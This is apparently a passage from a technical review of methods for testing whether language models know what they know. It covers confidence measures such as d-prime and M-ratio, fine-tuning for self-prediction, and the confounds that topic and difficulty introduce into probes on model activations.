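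Many models had a positive lift, but a model could change its answers without anticipating them. Ackerman used the multiple-choice sets and the models that reveal probabilities to set out what three rival strategies predict.

| Strategy | Above chance on questions first answered wrongly | Picks its baseline second choice more often than chance | Higher entropy than at baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
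| Choose at random | No | No | No prediction |
| Choose an implausible option | No prediction | No | No prediction |
| Add random noise | No prediction | No prediction | Yes |
| Anticipate its own answer | No prediction | Yes | No prediction |

Every model with a positive lift scored above chance on the questions it had first answered wrong, so none was choosing at random. Most favoured their earlier second choice. Several, including Grok 3 and Qwen 3, had higher entropy in the game, which is consistent with added noise. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1, released between July 2024 and April 2025, had a lift on both sets that none of the rival explanations accounted for. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, run without step-by-step reasoning, had such a lift only on the science questions.

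Another strategy fits the results of those three models. Without representing any earlier answer, the model could rank the options as usual and lower the score of the top one, so that it tended to pick its old second choice. If it lowered the score only slightly, it would switch mainly when the top two options were close. All the models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain at baseline, and even the best made only about half the changes they should have. Singh and colleagues raised much the same objection to Binder's work on self-prediction.

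### Agents that learn from rewards and penalties

Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025), in *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, applied an animal procedure to machines more directly. They tested reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, and vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each system had to tell apart two stimuli of varying similarity. It was rewarded for a correct choice and penalized for a wrong one, and it could also make no choice. The researchers measured how often the systems made no choice as the similarity varied, and found "some limited evidence" of uncertainty monitoring. The abstract gives no figures for either kind of system.

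Even a strong result from the reinforcement-learning agents would be hard to interpret. They can see how similar the stimuli are, so they can learn to abstain on similar pairs after losing reward on them. Le Pelley had to argue that a monkey might learn this way, whereas these agents are designed to learn from reward. Reinforcement alone should therefore make them abstain more often on similar pairs. It would be more informative to use forced trials at each level of similarity, or to test the agents on a new kind of stimulus without further training.

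### Separating sensitivity from bias and skill

A count of correct self-reports depends on both a model's sensitivity (how well it distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't) and its criterion (how readily it claims to know). Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) show this with three models from late 2025 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked each model trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether it knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's claims matched its results most often, 91% of the time, but it claimed to know 96% of the answers and got 93% right. Its *d′*, a measure of sensitivity, was only 0.68, compared with 0.94 for GPT-5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

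This *d′* still depends on skill at the task. A model with clearer evidence about the right answer also has clearer evidence about whether it is right, so its ratings improve even if it monitors itself no better. Psychologists correct for this with meta-*d′*, the *d′* that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual *d′* on the task gives the efficiency:

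*M*-ratio = meta-*d′* / *d′*.

If a model's answers have a *d′* of 2 and its ratings are as good as those of an ideal observer with a *d′* of 1.4, the ratio is 0.7. A ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all the information the model used to answer.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, all from August or September 2025. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. With at least 10,000 trials for each estimate, the *M*-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. AUROC sometimes gave the opposite ranking. For example, DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on the positive-or-negative task than Mistral had on the speech-or-writing task, but a lower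 *M*-ratio, because AUROC mostly reflected how easy the task was.

In a further experiment, Servajean and Servajean warned the models that one of the two answers was risky. GPT-5 then gave that answer less readily in all three tasks, and the other models usually did too. The models can therefore adjust their criterion for giving an answer according to its risk.

None of this establishes a second-order state, and Servajean and Servajean do not claim that the models really monitor themselves. The ideal observer in the definition rates its confidence by how far its evidence lies from the dividing line. The simulated animal with a noisy impression and two cut-offs does the same, so it would score an *M*-ratio of 1 without representing its own state. A high ratio means that little information is lost between answer and rating, whatever process connects them.

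The measure also requires a choice between two answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, withdrew earlier *M*-ratios for open-ended trivia because such questions offer no such choice. Computing the ratio anyway derives both of its terms from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces it close to 1. Cacioli replaced it with the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

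metacognitive information = *I*(correct; confidence) / *H*(correct),

where *I* is the information the two variables share and *H* is the entropy of correctness. For confidence, Cacioli used the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the share was 0.30 for Llama 3 8B Base, 0.26 for its instruction-tuned version, 0.21 for Mistral 7B and 0.15 for Gemma 2 9B, all small models from 2024.

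In an earlier version of this study, Mistral ranked first, at 0.33, and less accurate models appeared to have more informative confidence. Both results came from marking errors. The automatic scorer often failed to recognise a correct answer inside a longer sentence, and it missed 53% of one model's correct answers but 26% of another's. With better marking, Mistral fell to third place and the inverse relation disappeared. Any study of whether a system can tell its right answers from its wrong ones needs accurate marking, because a marking error that varies with answer length can look like a difference in self-knowledge.

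### Fine-tuning for self-knowledge

Training a model to report its own accuracy clearly improves the reports. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found that stated confidence was essentially unrelated to accuracy before training and tracked it substantially better afterwards in all 10 models it covers. But a model could improve just as much by learning which questions sound hard, and that cue may fail when the questions change.

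Steyvers and colleagues tested how far the training carries over. They sampled several answers to each question, measured how often the answers matched, and trained the model to state the accuracy usually found at that level of agreement. For GPT-4.1-mini, the AUROC of its confidence on school mathematics rose from 0.53 to 0.76. After training on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia together, the AUROC also rose from 0.71 to 0.75 on medical questions and from 0.58 to 0.63 on legal questions.

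The improvement did not transfer to a different way of expressing confidence. Training GPT-4.1-mini to pick which of two questions it was more likely to get right did not improve its confidence ratings for single questions, and training on ratings did not improve its comparisons. Steyvers and colleagues infer that the model learned two separate routines. Some transfer would be expected if it had learned to use one general sense of certainty for both tasks. Training on both tasks together raised the AUROC for ratings on medical questions to 0.79, but it worsened Llama 3.1 70B's comparisons in new domains.

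Park and colleagues used a different method and got broader transfer. They made many copies of a model with small random changes to its weights, scored each copy, and shifted the model's weights towards those of the best-scoring copies. On each question, a copy earned one point for answering correctly and one for correctly saying whether it knew the answer. The *d′* of Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model from 2024, rose from 0.20 to 0.93, while its accuracy hardly changed. When a new prompt let it reply "I don't know", its choice to answer or decline matched its baseline results on 65% of questions, up from 52%.

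They also tried to rule out familiarity. They first taught the same model half of a set of questions and answers about invented events, then trained it to judge its knowledge using only ordinary trivia. Its *d′* on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65. This resembles Hampton's trials without a sample, because the experimenters decided what the model learned. The control excludes familiarity from the model's original training, but the model had also seen the taught questions themselves. It answered about half of all the questions correctly, roughly as expected if it knew only the taught half, so it could have claimed to know whatever looked familiar. Such familiarity is specific to this model, but recognising a question differs from checking whether the answer is available.

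Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, added the comparison that these studies lack. They trained each of three models to predict its own accuracy on various kinds of visual task, and trained a second copy of each to predict a different model's accuracy. They tested both copies on kinds of task left out of training. The table gives the error in the average prediction, in percentage points, and a partial correlation that measures how well the predictions match a model's own strengths and weaknesses after controlling for difficulty shared across models.

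| Model | Trained on the accuracy of | Predicted minus actual accuracy | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | No training | +15.6 | +0.08 |
| | Itself | +2.3 | −0.49 |
| | GLM-4.6V-Flash | −7.5 | −0.31 |
| Gemma-4-31B | No training | +12.8 | +0.12 |
| | Itself | −0.9 | −0.11 |
| | GLM-4.6V-Flash | −9.1 | −0.11 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | No training | +14.8 | −0.01 |
| | Itself | +0.2 | +0.36 |
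| | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | +7.6 | +0.40 |

Training each model on its own results taught it its general level of accuracy, but not which tasks were hard for it in particular. Training GLM-4.6V-Flash on another model's results worked just as well (last row), so its +0.36 does not show self-knowledge, although it would have seemed to without that comparison.

In the same study, Kim and Moon reported in November 2026 on predictions from the newest models, including GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an average accuracy of 86% and reached 87%, but it predicted that it would do worst at finding details in high-resolution images, where it scored 94%. Across 26 open models, a model's predictions could be used to identify the harder of two kinds of task 52% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 94% using the average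 accuracy of the other models.

Such predictions are a poor basis for delegating. Kim and Moon simulated handing questions to a stronger system, starting with the kinds of task a model expected to do worst on. On a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is the ideal one, the open models scored 0.02. The three trained models improved from 0.10 to 0.59 after training on their own results, and to 0.49 after training on another model's results. For the open models, ordering the tasks by the other models' average accuracy scored 0.84.

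Information about a model's particular strengths and weaknesses, missing from its advance predictions, appeared once it began to answer. Kim and Moon averaged the probability each model gave its own answers on five unmarked questions of each kind. In the open models, this average had a partial correlation of +0.26 with the model's particular strengths and weaknesses. The figure was −0.01 when they used another model's probabilities on the same questions, so the signal did not come from the questions alone. With all the questions, the figure was +0.78 for GPT-6 Luna and +0.49 for GPT-6.1 Terra, compared with −0.03 and −0.45 for their advance predictions. Each figure for a single model rests on only 11 kinds of task. Asking the open models for their confidence right after each answer recovered little of this signal (+0.13).

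## Probes compared with what the question alone reveals

Kim and Moon compared each model's answer probabilities with another model's on the same questions. Many probing studies lack such a comparison. They report that a probe predicts which questions a model will answer correctly, but a probe can do that by recognising the kind of question.

Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 science questions correctly and 20% of 500 history questions. A researcher trains a probe on the model's activations, and the only thing the probe picks up is the topic. It gives every science question a score of 1 and every history question a score of 0. The AUROC compares each of the 500 questions the model got right with each of the 500 it got wrong, which makes 250,000 pairs:

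| Question answered correctly | Question answered wrongly | Pairs | Probe's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | History | 400 × 400 = 160,000 | Right |
| Science | Science | 400 × 100 = 40,000 | Tie |
| History | History | 100 × 400 = 40,000 | Tie |
| History | Science | 100 × 100 = 10,000 | Wrong |

A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (160,000 + 40,000) / 250,000 = 0.80, about the same as the Llama probe's 0.804 on trivia. Within science alone or history alone, every question has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.50 and the probe cannot identify which questions the model will get wrong.

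Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula that separates the two parts:

AUROC over all pairs = *λ* × AUROC within groups + (1 − *λ*) × AUROC between groups,

where *λ* is the share of pairs whose two members belong to the same group. In the example, *λ* is 80,000 / 250,000 = 0.32, and the AUROC between topics is 160,000 / 170,000, or 0.94. The total is 0.32 × 0.50 + 0.68 × 0.94 = 0.80. The more groups a test contains, the smaller *λ* usually becomes, and the less the overall figure depends on what happens inside any of them.

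### What random labels can rule out

The best-known control for probes addresses a different problem. A probe is a trained classifier, and a powerful one can learn a task from almost any sufficiently detailed input, whether or not the model's activations are organised around that task.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that sorted words into 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison they built a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech and keeps it in every sentence. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which label goes with which word. The measure of interest is the difference:

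selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because the network could learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, its high accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. When Hewitt and Liang made its hidden layer much smaller, accuracy on the real task hardly changed and selectivity rose to about 16 points.

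Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may arise because word identities are easier to read there. Researchers still use control tasks, as Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) do in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*.

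However, random labels do not remove topic or difficulty cues from the original task. If the topic-only probe predicts success for science and failure for history, it is right 80% of the time. When every question is given a random label instead, no probe can predict the labels of new questions, so control accuracy is 50%. The topic-only probe then has a selectivity of 30 points, more than the linear probe on ELMo's first layer. It passes because it uses a real link between topic and success instead of memorising labels, and the control breaks that link only in the control task.

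The control is also less informative for questions than for words because questions, unlike words, seldom appear in both the training and test data. Control accuracy would therefore be close to chance for almost any probe, and selectivity would reduce to accuracy minus chance.

### Estimating what the question contributes

A control for topic and difficulty has to predict the model's success without looking inside the model. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) turn this idea into a measure in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. Like Ashuach and colleagues, they separate question-side from model-side information in the activations.

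They had Llama 3 8B answer factual questions, marked the answers, and trained a small neural network to predict the marks from Llama's activations before the answer. They then gave the same questions to sBERT, a model with only 22.7 million parameters that turns a sentence into a list of numbers summarising its meaning. A second network of the same design learned to predict Llama's marks from sBERT's numbers. Its score is the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE. The remainder is their estimate of self-awareness:

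model-side contribution ≈ score from Llama's activations − AQE.

Seo and colleagues' method relies on the assumptions that sBERT can capture a question's topic and form about as well as Llama can, that it stores few facts, and that which facts it stores is unrelated to which facts Llama stores.

They also looked for the cues that make Llama's marks predictable. Some come from incomplete answer keys. In the ParaRel dataset, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. Llama is marked wrong if it answers "mathematics". A probe can therefore learn to predict failure whenever a question is about someone's field of work.

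Topic is another cue, since Llama got most questions right in some ParaRel categories and most wrong in others. Question type is also a cue. On Mintaka, a set of trivia questions written by crowdworkers, Llama answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly but 40% of those with numerical answers.

Seo and colleagues criticise the SelfAware dataset on similar grounds. It tests whether a model can recognise unanswerable questions, such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?". The right classification is the same for every model, however much it knows about mountains, so the test measures reading comprehension.

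Across six datasets, the question-only network had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83. The table compares it with the probe on four of them, before and after the researchers removed some cues by dropping certain types of question or testing on topics absent from training. The differences come from unrounded scores. The last column divides each difference by the largest possible difference, which is 1 minus the question-only score.

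| Dataset | Question only (AQE) | Probe on Llama | Difference | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 | 35% |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 | 30% |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 | 31% |
| Mintaka, no yes-or-no or numerical questions | 0.641 | 0.757 | 0.116 | 32% |
| Mintaka, same exclusions and new topics | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 | 29% |
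| HotpotQA | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.104 | 35% |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 | 40% |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 | 50% |
| Explain, new topics | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 | 17% |

Two table entries differ from figures in the paper. The paper gives Mintaka's difference as 0.085, but the two scores it reports are 0.104 apart. It also reports two question-only scores for the full HotpotQA, 0.701 and 0.684, and the table uses the higher one.

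The most striking result is on ParaRel, where a small model with no access to Llama achieves most of the probe's score of 0.888. The probe's score alone could therefore lead a researcher to overestimate how well Llama represents what it knows. Both scores fall sharply on new topics.

Seo and colleagues also note that the difference grew in most cases once they had removed question-side cues, and infer that the probe then makes more use of model-side information. The last column suggests instead that the difference grew because lower question-only scores left the probe more room to improve. With a question-only score of 0.826, the probe could gain at most 0.174, and with a score of 0.576 it could gain 0.424. As a share of the possible gain, the ParaRel result fell slightly and the Mintaka results barely changed. On Explain, which asks for a free-form description of a person, place or work,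 the share fell from a half to about a sixth.

### What the subtraction measures

The estimate assumes that the contributions of the two kinds of information can be added. This cannot be true of raw AUROC scores, because two useless sources would score 0.5 each and sum to a perfect 1. The assumption makes sense only for gains above chance, and even then it fails when the sources overlap or interact.

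The estimate is too low when the topic and the model's internal state overlap in what they predict, because the subtraction credits the overlap entirely to the topic. If some internal state in the science and history test encoded exactly which questions the model would get right, a probe that reads this state would score 1.00. The topic alone scores 0.80, so the subtraction would credit the model with 0.20, even though the internal state by itself would score 0.50 above chance.

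Seo and colleagues describe AQE as a special case of Shapley analysis, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. A full Shapley value would average the internal state's contribution when added after the topic (0.20) and when added before it (0.50), giving 0.35. They can measure only the contribution after the topic, because nobody knows how to isolate the model-side part of Llama's activations. The same perfect signal therefore scores 0.20, 0.35 or 0.50, depending on whether one uses the contribution after the topic, the average, or the contribution before it.

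Interaction can shift the estimate in the other direction. For example, a model might get half the questions right in each topic. In science, it is right when its recall is strong and wrong when its recall is weak. In history, the pattern is reversed because its strong memories are popular myths. Topic and strength of recall each score 0.50 alone, but a probe that combines them scores 1.00. Subtracting the topic score then assigns the whole gain of 0.50 to strength of recall, even though strength of recall predicts nothing by itself.

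A weak question-only predictor also inflates the estimate. If Llama's activations encode that a name is obscure and sBERT's embeddings do not, subtracting the question-only score leaves the effect of that obscurity in the estimate of Llama's self-awareness.

Results have depended on which text predictor the probe was compared with. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, probes beat predictors that used only word frequencies or question length. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a stronger text predictor on trivia, and it beat their probe.

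*LLMs Encode Their Failures* offers some evidence that a success probe captures more than how hard people find a question. When GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, reasoned for longer, the probe's predictions of the model's success matched human difficulty less closely. But a question can be hard for language models in general without being hard for people, and that difficulty would still be information available from the question alone.

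The difference between the two scores is therefore best understood as how much activations improve on one particular predictor. That is useful, especially for an engineer deciding whether a probe is worth running, but it is not a clean measure of self-knowledge.

### Predicting a refusal and predicting a mistake

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, reports this improvement directly, without treating it as a measure of self-awareness. The study's 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema cover well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the model's training data ended. Without the obscure facts, a probe could do well just by detecting recent dates.

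Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, got 235 questions right, refused 147 and gave wrong answers to 402, which Kazei calls confabulations. Kazei trained linear probes on the model's activations just before its first word and compared each probe with the best of four classifiers that did not use activations. One classifier used word frequencies. The other three used features such as the question's length and whether it mentioned a year. Of these three, one also used the question's subject, and another used both its subject and its expected difficulty. The table gives accuracy in percent.

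| What is predicted | Always guessing the commoner outcome | Best prompt-only classifier | Probe | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, before the training cut-off | 52.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure facts only | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, after the cut-off | 62.6 | 77.4 | 87.0 | +9.6 |

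On questions from before the cut-off, the correctness probe beat guessing by 32 points, but a classifier without access to the activations beat guessing by 29. At distinguishing refusals from wrong answers, the probe beat the best alternative, the word-frequency classifier, by 7.4 points.

Kazei's explanation is that the model itself produces the refusal, so the activations just before the first word, which are part of that computation, must encode it somehow. Correctness, however, depends on how the answer relates to the world, which the model need not represent. A model that has learned a wrong date from its training data may be in the same internal state as one that has learned the right date, and nothing inside either model would show which date is correct.

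A refusal should be readable for this reason, but that does not mean the model refuses because it detects its own ignorance. When Kazei translated the probe's direction into words, the top ten were all versions of "as". Qwen's refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff", so the probe was largely detecting the opening the model was about to write. All 147 refusals were to questions about events after the cut-off, and Qwen never refused an obscure question, even though it got two-thirds of them wrong. The probe detects something specific to the model, but it seems to be a plan to use a stock phrase, apparently triggered by a recent date.

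The argument also does not show that activations must contain little information about correctness. A correct answer often depends on how well the model has stored a fact, and its activations could reflect that. This seems to be the case for Llama 3.2 3B. On balanced samples from PopQA, a set of factual questions about entities of varying popularity, its correctness probe beat the best prompt-only classifier by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. On TriviaQA, the margins were 21.3 points for Llama and 9.6 for Qwen. Most of Llama's advantage remained when Kazei excluded the questions Llama refused to answer.

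Qwen3-4B is larger than this Llama but gained only 5.8 points on PopQA, so size does not explain the contrast. Kazei suspects the cause is Llama's later training, in which Meta taught Llama 3 models to refuse questions they had been answering confidently but wrongly. This is plausible, but the two families differ in many other ways. The prompt-only classifiers are also fairly simple, so part of Llama's gain could come from information in the question that they missed.

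On balanced samples of Kazei's own questions, the same Llama model gained only 0.9 points. It answered 81% of questions from before the cut-off correctly and 0.2% of those from after it, a more extreme version of the science and history example. The date alone nearly determines whether the model answers correctly, so a probe can add almost nothing. A small gain can therefore reflect the choice of questions as much as what the model represents.

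### Comparing within a topic and within a question

A researcher can compare questions only with others in the same category, instead of subtracting a question-only score. This lowers the topic-only probe's score to 0.50. But the model's accuracy can still vary between subtopics. If its 80% in science consists of 95% in physics and 65% in biology, with equal numbers of questions, a probe that can only tell physics from biology scores 0.73 within science. Similarly, Kazei's obscure questions all belong to one category of difficulty, but simple features of the text predicted the outcome 83% of the time, compared with 67% for guessing.

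The strictest version of this approach compares several attempts at the same question. Any predictor that uses only the question gives every attempt the same score, so its AUROC within the question is exactly 0.50. Bulut applied this test to the claim that a model's early reasoning reveals whether it will succeed. A measure of difficulty that ignored the reasoning scored 0.873 on 192,000 solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that predicts success from the beginning of the reasoning. After four tokens, it scored 0.849 across all questions but only 0.496 among attempts at the same question.

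In a separate test on two small models, Bulut's baseline used the topic, the human difficulty rating and simple text features, and had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding signals from the first 512 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC to 0.85. The 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so the experiment does not exclude a moderate benefit.

For claims about stored knowledge, though, comparing attempts at the same question is too strict, because whether a model has stored a fact doesn't change between attempts. The Llama trivia probe reads the same activations on every attempt, so the probe would score 0.50 within a question even if it perfectly detected whether Llama had stored the fact. Separating stored knowledge from a question's general difficulty requires comparing different models on the same question, as Kim and Moon did with answer probabilities.

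Comparing attempts suits claims about how a particular line of reasoning is going, and it has produced a positive result for such claims. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) probed a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs each token through the same layers four times. Using the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles, from attempts that had not yet stated an answer, the probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758. On 1,164 further puzzles, simple features of the question combined with the model's confidence in its own tokens predicted success about as well. Adding the activations improved the prediction by only about 0.05, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

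However, the probe scored a correct attempt higher than an incorrect attempt at the same puzzle 74% of the time. Difficulty cannot explain that result, because it is the same for both attempts. But the result comes from only 73 pairs, and the same test was inconclusive on school mathematics and on a second version of the model. A language model that Kirin trained to read the same 48 tokens as text also did about as well as the probe, so much of the signal was already visible in the text of the attempts.

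## Probes compared with what the output already reveals

The words a language model prints are only part of its output. Before each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Software turns the logits into probabilities and picks one token. Someone who sees the probabilities as well as the text can compare the chosen token's probability with those of the alternatives, without access to the model's activations.

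This comparison matters for the popular claim that models know more than they say. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on activations, with only a few dozen labelled examples, often estimates statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that a classifier reading the activations at the exact answer tokens detects errors better than existing methods. But written text is a weak baseline, because a probe that outperforms it may have found only information that the model's output probabilities already reveal.

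### Ranking a thousand answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set the activations against the probabilities. On their definition, a model knows a fact to the extent that it ranks correct answers above plausible wrong ones. A method of scoring answers to a question earns

*K* = share of (correct, wrong) answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher.

*K* works like an AUROC for a single question. External knowledge is the *K* of a score that uses only the model's probabilities, and internal knowledge is the *K* of a score that may also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score has a clearly higher average *K* than every external score.

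There were three external scores: the probability that the model generates the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True), the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations for a question together with a candidate answer.

One of their examples asks who makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model:

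| Candidate | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. The probe had a higher *K* than every external score for all three models on all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to 0.70 against 0.50. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral 7B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%.

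In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts and the researchers had to add it by hand. The researchers trained the probe on correct answers that the model gave by default and wrong answers from random sampling, so it could have learned to favour answers the model is likely to give. This result is harder to dismiss because that bias would have lowered the ranking of an answer the model never gives.

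The 40% figure is less secure. The definition requires an internal score to beat every external score, but Gekhman and colleagues tested just three. Only the probe was trained on labelled answers. They excluded the people and products in the test from its training data, but it could still have learned general signs of a correct answer, such as a more specific name. A second probe given the answers without the questions would measure how much those signs contribute.

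The gap in ranking also brought little practical benefit. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Picking the most probable of the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and picking the one the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. The probe would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

### A model that always answers yes

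Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, looked for where the information gets lost between activations and text. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed. The other half each differed from a valid conclusion by one change that altered the meaning, such as an added "not". Kazei doubted that activations must encode correctness, because correctness depends on the outside world. That doubt has less force here, since the premises contain everything the model needs.

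The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But a linear probe on its 18th layer distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 when tested on forms of argument absent from the probe's training data. This looks like a clear case of a model that knows the answer but does not give it.

Villuri and colleagues then examined the logit margin, the difference between the model's raw scores for the two possible answers:

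*m* = logit(YES) − logit(NO).

A model that has to choose between the two words answers YES whenever *m* is above zero. The margin had an AUROC of 0.887 with no probe and no training. The model still favoured YES when the conclusion was invalid, but less strongly. On average, the margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

The model was therefore fairly sensitive to validity but had its criterion, the cut-off between the two responses, in the wrong place. The margin's *d′* was 1.72. If the margins for valid and invalid conclusions follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between the peaks gives

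accuracy = Φ(*d′* / 2) = Φ(0.86) ≈ 0.81,

where Φ is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below a value. Villuri and colleagues got almost exactly this result. They fitted a single number, the cut-off, on 29 of the 30 forms of argument and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each form. The best cut-off was about 2.93 instead of 0, and it raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. The monkey that put its dividing line between sparse and dense displays too low had a milder version of the same problem.

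Setting the cut-off at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labelled examples, but it requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid. Including four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. It moved the average margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero and raised accuracy to 81.4%, while leaving the order of the margins largely unchanged (rank correlation 0.79). The examples seem mainly to have shifted the model's criterion rather than taught it logic.

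Before its developers trained it to please users, the model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations and answered YES nearly every time, so its tendency to say yes did not begin with that training.

A misplaced cut-off cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because *K* depends only on the order of the scores, which the cut-off does not affect. The comparable figure here is the difference in AUROC between probe and margin, which was 0.076 for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.010 for one with 4 billion and 0.008 for one with 8 billion. In the two larger models, the output scores ranked conclusions almost as well as the probe did. Those models were also good at the task, whereas the models that Gekhman and colleagues tested had to recall obscure facts and usually failed, so both results may be right.

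The 8B model's written answers had a different fault. Of its 1,200 replies, 113 contained neither YES nor NO, which lowered its accuracy to 84.8%, below the 4B model's 93.2%. Applying a fitted cut-off to the 8B model's margin instead gave 94.2% accuracy.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might reveal nothing about the truth. The AUROCs of the margin and the probe together indicate which one applies:

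| Regime | Margin | Probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Moving the cut-off |
| Concealed | About 0.5 | High | Reading the activations |
| Absent | Low | Low | Neither |

The model that always answered YES was mostly miscalibrated, with a small concealed remainder. "Absent" means only that a linear probe found nothing more at any layer. A different kind of probe might find something.

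One of their results does not fit the table. They asked the 4B model to reply "B" if the premises supported the conclusion and "A" if they did not. With one ordering of the options, the margin's AUROC was 0.03, so it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. The output scores still contained the verdict, but the model had swapped the letters' meanings. Swapping the letters back would fix this, but moving the cut-off would not.

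The logic task also has a weakness, because an invalid conclusion may simply sound odd. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 with them. For conclusions made invalid by a negation, it scored 0.933 without the premises. The premises made a much larger difference when the invalid conclusion used the same words but swapped who did what to whom, with the probe scoring 0.915 with them and 0.592 without. Much of the headline 0.96 therefore reflects how plausible a sentence sounds, and the same cue may account for part of the margin's 0.887.

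A second task removes this cue. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up, and the candidate answer gives its final position. Every false position is the true end point of another path with the same number of moves. True and false answers therefore cover the same set of positions, so a position alone cannot show that an answer is wrong. A probe given only the candidate answer scored 0.500, which is chance.

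The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was little hidden knowledge to find. This is a useful check on the method, since a high probe score here would have been suspect. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

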